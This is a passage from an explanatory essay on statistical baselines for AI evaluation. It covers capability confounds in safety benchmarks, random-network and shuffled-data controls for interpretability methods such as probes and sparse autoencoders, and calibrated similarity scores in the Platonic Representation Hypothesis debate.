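Schäfer and Schwarz's approach could settle the matter by comparing ordinary validations with ones in which the researchers chose the judge, prompt and sample in advance and published whatever they found. Without that comparison, we know only that the median kappa is 0.78 among the judges that researchers chose to report. The typical judge is probably somewhat worse.

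### Background correlation

Measures with no specific connection often correlate. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, describes what psychologists call the crud factor, the idea that "everything correlates with everything else", citing the psychologist Paul Meehl and a 2020 paper by Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens. For example, richer people tend to be healthier and to have spent longer in school, so two measures that each depend on income will usually correlate a little. A small correlation can therefore be real and statistically significant but provide almost no evidence about the theory a researcher wants to test.

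AI models have a strong source of background correlation in general capability. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at answering questions about law or medicine as well. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how far the same is true of safety benchmarks:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which included tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
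2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variance, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low, and many safety benchmarks correlated with capability well above that level. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, correlated at 0.79, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers, at 0.62. Ren and colleagues warned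 that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

We can also use these figures to estimate how much two metrics would agree because of capability alone. If two metrics have only capability in common, their expected correlation is the product of their correlations with capability. For MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, that is 0.79 × 0.62, or about 0.49. Two metrics could therefore come close to Cohen's threshold for a "large" correlation without sharing anything specific to safety.

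The 2024 panel ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time. A range this wide tends to raise correlations because differences in capability outweigh other differences between models. Later measurements vary much more. Wang and colleagues compared 18 to 21 models on agent benchmarks, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to harmful behaviour, used ratings from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared eight safety benchmarks on 134 models.

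| Measures compared | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and success at retail tasks | 0.60 | Wang and colleagues |
| Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | Wang and colleagues |
| Pairs of agent-safety benchmarks (median) | 0.22 | Wang and colleagues |
| LMArena rating and low propensity for harm | 0.10 | *PropensityBench* |
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both tests of refusal | 0.89 | *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* |
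| Either of those and OR-Bench-Hard, a test of needless refusal | −0.67 to −0.77 | *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* |

No single background value fits all of these. More capable models tend to score better on some safety metrics and worse on others, and models that reliably refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones.

The background correlation can differ even between two ways of scoring the same answers. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues studied, asks models whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When the researchers averaged each model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the result correlated with MMLU, a general knowledge test, at 0.71. When they counted only how often each model labelled safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16.

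Shared methods can also make benchmark scores agree. Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks correlate because they measure the same concept or because they use the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an LLM. Both mattered, but format had about twice the effect (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a benchmark used an LLM judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about −0.06. Two safety metrics that both rely on an LLM judge may therefore agree partly because of the judge.

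They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to detect social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the passage doesn't say. A model may answer "John" instead of "not answerable" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Comparing several correlations can reveal this kind of problem, which one correlation alone would hide.

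### Where a correlation of 0.60 falls

The two safety metrics scored on 20 models correlate at 0.60. That would be in the top 3% of the 708 correlations in Gignac and Szodorai's psychological survey, but below average for the capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. If both metrics are meant to measure refusal, 0.60 also looks low compared with the 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The psychological survey is the least relevant of the three comparisons because it mostly covers relations between different traits and outcomes in people.

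For a better comparison, the team can score the same 20 models on several benchmarks that have no specific connection to its safety metrics, preferably with the same scoring format. If these benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.55, a correlation of 0.60 gives the team little reason to think that its metrics share anything beyond what most benchmarks share.

Twenty models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.60 from one of 0.55. Even if the team knew that the background correlation was exactly 0.55, it would need about 1,400 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 95% interval for the team's correlation, 0.21 to 0.82, also includes 0.22, the median correlation Wang and colleagues found between agent-safety benchmarks.

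The team can learn more by measuring capability directly and calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how closely the metrics agree among models of equal capability. If r(AB) is the correlation between the metrics, and r(AG) and r(BG) are their correlations with general capability, the partial correlation is:

[r(AB) − r(AG) · r(BG)] / √[(1 − r(AG)²) · (1 − r(BG)²)]

The answer depends heavily on how closely the two metrics follow capability:

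| Each metric's correlation with capability | Correlation expected from capability alone | Partial correlation when r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Most of the agreement remains when the correlation is 0.40, Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation, but very little remains when it is 0.74. In the latter case, with 20 models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.36 to 0.54.

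The right figure depends on which models a developer wants to compare. If they range from very weak to very strong, one metric can help predict their ranking on the other, even if the two correlate only because of capability. If they are leading models of similar capability, the correlation of 0.60 is misleading and 0.12 is the better guide.

Adjusting for capability can also remove real agreement. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Two good measures of accident risk should then both correlate with capability, and the partial correlation would understate how well they agree. The team should report the partial correlation alongside the original 0.60 and each metric's correlation with capability.

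## Comparing a score with what random models produce

Some researchers judge a score only by its margin over a null baseline, which is the score for a case that lacks what they are looking for. They do this because comparing a score with a field's usual results doesn't help if those results are inflated too. If a method gives high scores to everything, each new high score will look normal. For claims about what a model has learned, the baseline usually comes from a randomized model, which has the same architecture but random weights. An automatic interpretability score of 0.85 is impressive if a randomized model scores 0.50, but nearly worthless if it scores 0.84.

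*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability needs checks against similar false findings, since many of its methods find plausible explanations even in random networks.

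### Early tests on saliency maps and probes

Comparison with random models became prominent in interpretability through saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a normal classifier with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change in both tests.

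Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the output, changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients and produces cleaner pictures, barely changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. They had looked convincing partly because they traced the outlines of objects.

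The measured agreement depended on the choice of score. With a method called Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after stayed high when they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the decision, but it fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

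For probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and randomized the labels instead. Their probes read the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one each time the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

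| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached most of its accuracy by memorizing words. The baseline also made it unclear which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

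### Features that are easy to describe

Random models pose a bigger problem for automatic interpretability scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of the models:

- the ordinary trained model
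- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a model with random weights except for the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens
- the model's own starting weights, from before any training
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

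They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each. They tested the descriptions with fuzzing, in which a scoring model sees passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The trained and random versions were also generally closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. Their scores differed more clearly in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which automatic scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. A baseline measured on a small model therefore can't replace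 one measured on a large model.

Heap and colleagues retested two model sizes with SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and the results were similar. They also trained very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores.

The scores are similar partly because many features from the random models were active on only one word. In the examples from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "Fest". A description that names the word will predict such a feature's activity well. A random network can produce these features because it still gives each token its own consistent pattern of activations. The noise control removes that consistency, so it doesn't produce high scores.

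Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature depends on single tokens by calculating an entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its most active passages, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy stayed lower and didn't rise in this way.

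High entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, since the noise control had the highest entropy. Informative features are active on many different tokens and still match their descriptions, and only the trained model had such features. In the random models, descriptions got worse as features covered more tokens. An average score over 100 features hides this difference, because features tied to single words can raise it as much as abstract ones.

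Heap and colleagues show convincingly that a high average score is not evidence that SAE features reflect anything the model learned. They don't make the broader claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they call their entropy analysis preliminary.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A score can also be high because the SAE has so many features to choose from. To test this, researchers have to randomize the SAE and leave the language model alone. An SAE has two parts. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder stores one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones to rebuild the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

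- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, while the decoder and the activation thresholds train.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains as usual.

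The headline comparison is between baselines and fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These look like three near ties, but they don't come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder gave the figures for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder gave the one for probing. The full results for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B are less even:

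| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With another type of SAE, the two fully frozen baselines explained about 0.6 of the variance, still far below 0.85. No baseline comes close to the trained SAE in every column.

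The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)) along any new direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAE can move each direction much closer to something useful in the data than chance would put it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random direction starting within the limit of any given true feature is practically zero. This rules out a close match but still allows a substantial partial one.

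They also tried stricter limits. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, which allows a new component of only about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. This supports their view that the SAE can do well with very little movement in its directions. The score with fully frozen directions was 0.55, so the result doesn't show that random directions are enough.

The soft-frozen baseline's interpretability score of 0.87 shows that features can be easy to describe when their decoder directions are nearly random, but not that random activation patterns are easy to describe. A description is tested against when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and this baseline trains its encoder without restriction. The frozen-encoder baseline is a direct test of random activation patterns, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

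Editing scores need their own baseline. In this test, researchers change some features so that the model outputs, for example, that Paris is in Japan, but still outputs that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that does nothing fails to change the intended fact but leaves the others alone, so it should score about 0.5. Consistent with this, one frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance.

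The trained SAE in the table scores 0.22 above 0.5, while the frozen decoder scores only 0.05 above it. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so baselines could match them with scores barely above 0.5.

The probing result holds up best once guessing is taken into account. Guessing scores 0.50, and the frozen decoder gets about 87% of the trained SAE's gain over that. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Chance may not be the whole explanation, because the encoder is still trained, but a good probing score doesn't require learned decoder directions.

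The trained SAEs usually beat the baselines. With three training runs each, the difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the margin is often small enough to make the original score misleading.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check directly whether SAEs found them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

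Both percentages can be true because the SAEs found mainly the most common features, and the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity at the frequencies used in the test. But another type of SAE, BatchTopK, showed a similar gap even when every feature was equally common. It explained about 67% of the variance and recovered only 3 of 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, at least in artificial data where the features are independent of one another.

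### A test against 100 random networks

A margin over a single random network could be luck, since random networks differ from one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that uses many of them:

1. Run the analysis on the trained model and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Create B random versions of the model.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each version, which for a probe includes training a new one.
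4. Count the random versions that score at least as high as the trained model.
5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of random versions scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained model, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The added 1 in the numerator means p can never be zero. The smallest possible value is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.01 with 100, so 20 networks can be enough for a significant result at the usual 0.05 level.

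The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes used the layers of BERT, a language model, to predict whether an IMDb film review was positive or negative. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so a sample larger than the 1,000 sentences used here might show a significant difference.

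In the second case, probes predicted words' parts of speech from BERT's layers. Only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but so do random networks, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and that information survives a pass through random layers.

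The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. For this task, the random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² (explained variance) of about 0.45, presumably because names from the same region appear in similar texts. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Probes on the trained layers did better, and in the final layers the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among random networks.

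A difference of 25 standard deviations is large only relative to the spread among the random networks, which barely differ from one another. The paper describes the trained layers as improving the score "slightly". Reporting only the comparison with guessing would credit the whole network with knowledge of geography that is mostly in its embeddings, and reporting only the p-value would hide how little the later layers add. Readers need the trained score, the average random score and the spread among the random networks.

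The paper itself calls beating random networks "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations of the same model can all pass.

### Structure that survives randomization

Defenders of a method can object that a random network still transforms real text, which has structure. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of this argument. Suppose an input is x = Dz plus noise, where only a few of the features in z are active and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise. The same features are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE that finds them in a random network has found real structure in the text.

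In the paper's experiments with small artificial networks, random layers sometimes made the data look even sparser. The paper leaves open how much this effect explains the results for Pythia.

The objection is correct, but it applies only to the modest claim that a description predicts where the feature is active, which can be just as true in a random network as in a trained one. Many interpretability researchers want to make the stronger claim that the model has learned the concept. A score that a random network matches is no evidence for this, because a random network hasn't learned anything. They need to show that the trained model scores higher than a random one. A developer who only wants a probe that detects a property reliably may not care whether the information comes from training or from the input.

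*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a similar objection to control tasks. It accepts that probes need controls but argues that random tags don't behave like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorize each word's tag. The paper proposes using control functions instead. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that the two approaches have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms, and found that in practice they lead to largely the same choice of probes.

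Selectivity can still mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results had suggested the opposite. Control tasks are based on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. If the model's activations make words easy to tell apart, the accuracy on random tags is partly due to the model.

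### Choosing what to randomize

Each null baseline removes something and keeps the rest, so a margin over it supports a different claim:

| What researchers randomize | What they keep | What a margin supports |
|---|---|---|
| All of a model's weights | architecture and input text | training produced part of the result |
| All weights except the embeddings | trained embeddings as well | later layers added something |
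| The tag of each word | trained model | the probe does more than memorize words |
| Part of an SAE | trained model | training that part of the SAE helped |

Small choices in how the random baseline is built also affect the comparison. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder explained 0.43 of the variance when they drew its directions evenly from all possible directions, and 0.57 when they drew them to match the overall spread of real activations. A researcher who wants a large margin can pick the weaker baseline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that results for saliency maps depended on the method of randomizing the weights. It is usually fairest to choose the strongest baseline that still lacks what the researcher claims to have found, and to name it before running the analysis.

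The result of this comparison can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains nothing except the digit. A good saliency map of a trained classifier should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may reasonably do so as well. In that case, similarity between the two maps is not evidence against the method that produced them.

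They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for the trained and random classifiers should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and the classifier had to name the object from one particular group. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted only the espresso for the trained classifier and both halves for the random one. The plain gradient did the same.

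Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation should depend on the model it explains. They worry that, on well-designed tasks, too many methods pass the test for it to help researchers choose between them. But their design suggests a way to improve other random baselines, which is to compare trained and random models on cases where learning ought to make a difference. For SAE features, this means looking at features that are active on many different tokens, where Heap and colleagues found the difference that their averages had hidden.

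### Methods that fail for other reasons

Guided Backpropagation is harder to judge. It does much worse than the plain gradient when researchers randomize the model's weights, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that it does clearly better on faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they measured faithfulness by blurring the parts of an image that a map rated most important and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell.

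Binder and colleagues give two main reasons for the conflict. The randomization test gives better scores to maps that change a lot, and pure noise changes as much as possible. They prove that uncorrelated maps score close to the best possible result on the usual similarity measure. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so they have an unfair advantage on the test.

The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after randomization. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay similar too, which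 would count against it in the test.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring isn't a perfect standard either, because it creates images unlike those the classifier learned from. They also accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

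This criticism applies less to the tests on SAEs and probes. In the saliency test, a method passes when its output changes, so noise passes easily. A probe or a feature description has to score higher on the trained model than on the random one, and noise would score badly on both. The point about partial randomization still applies, since a random network with trained embeddings keeps some of what the original learned and is therefore a harder baseline to beat. A small margin over it may understate how much the whole model has learned.

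### A random baseline for two safety metrics

Models with random weights would be a poor baseline for the two safety metrics that correlate at 0.60 across 20 models. Random models produce gibberish, so each metric would probably give them all nearly the same score, and a correlation is uninformative when the scores barely vary.

The nearest useful equivalent is a set of models without safety training. These models still differ in capability and writing style, so correlating the metrics across them would show how much the metrics agree because of those differences. As with adjusting for capability, using this correlation as a baseline could remove some real agreement, because the models may also differ in how harmful their answers are.

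Twenty models are again too few for a precise comparison. If a separate set of 20 models without safety training had a correlation of 0.45, the difference from 0.60 would have a p-value of about 0.54. Even if that set's correlation were zero, the p-value would be about 0.04.

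## Comparing a score with what shuffled data produce

A team that can't find models without safety training can still make a baseline from the scores it already has. It randomly reassigns the second metric's scores among the models and recalculates the agreement between the two metrics. The agreement scores from many such shuffles form a permutation baseline, which shows how high agreement can get by chance.

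Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this baseline into a calibrated score:

1. Calculate the agreement score s for the real pairing.
2. Shuffle the pairing and recalculate the score, at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and find the cutoff τ that only 5% of them exceed.
4. Calculate the calibrated score, where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1:

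calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

A score at or below the cutoff becomes 0, and perfect agreement stays at 1. The p-value uses the same formula as the test against 100 random networks, with shuffles in place of networks. The calibrated score resembles Cohen's kappa, except that it subtracts a level that chance agreement rarely reaches instead of the average level of chance agreement.

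For a correlation across 20 models, the cutoff is about 0.38. This is lower than the 0.44 given earlier because that figure covered correlations in either direction, and only positive ones count as agreement here. The two safety metrics correlate at 0.60, so their calibrated score is about 0.36.

Shuffling removes every reason for the metrics to agree, including a shared dependence on general capability. A correlation above 0.38 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still reflect general capability rather than anything specific to safety.

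### The best of many comparisons

The cutoff of 0.38 applies only if the team compared these two metrics and no others. Suppose it compared five metrics from one test suite with ten from another, and reported the pair that agreed best. If the 50 pairs were independent and none had a real relation, the best correlation would still reach 0.60 about 12% of the time. The cutoff has to rise with the number of pairs:

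| Independent pairs compared | Cutoff for the best correlation | Calibrated score for 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0 |

To find the right cutoff, the team must repeat its search in every shuffle, recalculating all 50 correlations and keeping the highest. Metrics in the same suite usually correlate, so the 50 pairs give fewer than 50 independent chances of a high score, and the cutoff will be somewhat below 0.65. The shuffles account for this automatically if each model's ten scores on the second suite stay together.

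### Similarity between unrelated networks

When researchers shuffle the data behind an ordinary correlation, the shuffled scores average zero. For scores that compare the activations of two networks, the shuffled average can be much higher.

This matters for the debate about whether AI models are becoming alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that networks converge on similar representations as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. To test this, researchers give images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then compare the two models' activations. Agreement rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper left open whether that was strong or poor alignment.

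Two scores are common in this debate:

- **Nearest-neighbour overlap** finds the k items most similar to each item in each network, and averages the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.
- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** measures how well the pattern of similarities among all items in one network matches the pattern in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For unrelated networks, the expected overlap is exactly k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. The score of 0.16 came from 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, for which the chance level is about 0.01. The score is therefore roughly 16 times the chance level, but still far below 1.

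CKA has a much higher chance level. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per item and each column centred on zero, then:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator sums the squared covariances between every dimension of one network and every dimension of the other. In unrelated data each covariance is close to zero, but squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling, and wider networks have more covariances to sum. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level therefore grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width, the number of entries in each activation.

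For random data that vary equally in every direction, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this gives:

| Width of both networks | CKA expected by chance | Overlap of 10 neighbours expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance levels are lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that CKA's chance level depends on this effective number of directions.

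Width also inflates CKA when there is a real relation. If the true CKA were 0.25, two networks of width 8,192 would score about 0.917 on 1,024 items, barely above the 0.889 expected by chance. Rescaling recovers the true value, since (0.917 − 0.889)/(1 − 0.889) is about 0.25. This is why the calibrated score subtracts the chance level and then divides by the difference between 1 and the chance level.

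### Searching for the best layer

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA score was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so chance alone could produce the rise in scores with size that the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

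As with the 50 pairs of metrics, researchers must repeat the search for each shuffle. They shuffle the captions, apply the same new order to every layer of the language model, recalculate the scores for all the layer pairs and keep the highest. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best doesn't work, because about 38 of 768 unrelated pairs would pass their own 5% cutoff. Shuffling each layer differently would set the cutoff too high, because it would treat neighbouring layers as independent chances when they are usually similar.

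### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

Gröger and colleagues reanalysed 204 pairs of models, made up of 12 language models and 17 vision models, on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each score, they calculated its correlation with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an analytical correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
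| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say the trend in global scores "largely disappears", which is a little strong given that the correlation is still 0.45.

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significant on both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the evidence that CKA rises with capability was weaker. A team that looked only at p-values would have missed the difference between the two scores.

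The clearest example of misleading raw scores is a version of CKA that gives weight only to items that are very close together. Its raw values were near 1.0, which suggests almost perfect agreement, but after calibration they were about zero and not significant for most pairs of models.

A score can also be well above chance but still low. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that alignment still rises with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But vision and language models remained much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind are.

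### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Neighbour overlap uses only nearby items and ignores their exact distances, while CKA uses all items and depends on their distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences.

You et al. compared networks using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common, which covers the whole set of items but ignores exact distances. They applied it to the same 204 pairs with 500 shuffles, repeating the search for the best layers in each shuffle. Agreement was significant for every pair, and the calibrated tree scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge globally as well as locally,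 as long as the score ignores exact distances.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. When a 1% mismatch cut the weight by about 63%, both scores fell to about 6% of their original values. Some drop was inevitable, since a stricter rule can only remove agreement. The change in the trend with model size is better evidence. Among vision models, the average rank correlation between size and tree agreement fell from 0.85 under the loosest rule to −0.17 under the strictest. Shrinking all the scores in proportion would have left that correlation unchanged.

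The claim about global convergence is weaker. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their measurements, these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't show that they became more common as models grew.

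### When the cutoff comes from another layer

Shi and colleagues also dispute the reanalysis of CKA. Its chance level varies from layer to layer, and the highest shuffled score tends to come from the layer where chance agreement is highest. The best real match may be in a different layer. Here is an invented example with two layers:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A, real score | 0.50 | 0.55 |
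| Layer A, chance level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Layer B, real score | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Layer B, chance level | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated score of the best layer | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Calibrated score of layer A alone | 0.44 | 0.50 |

In both models, layer A has the highest score on the real data, but the cutoff comes from layer B's scores on shuffled data. The match at layer A is better in the larger model, but the best layer's calibrated score is lower.

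Something similar happened in three of the four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested. These are the average rank correlations between model size and the best CKA across layers:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction in all four model families when the layer was fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end. The paper concludes that global convergence "remains open". The evidence for individual families is weak because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend.

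The trend in neighbour overlap isn't entirely reliable either. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, it changed from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues stopped clipping extreme activations before normalizing them.

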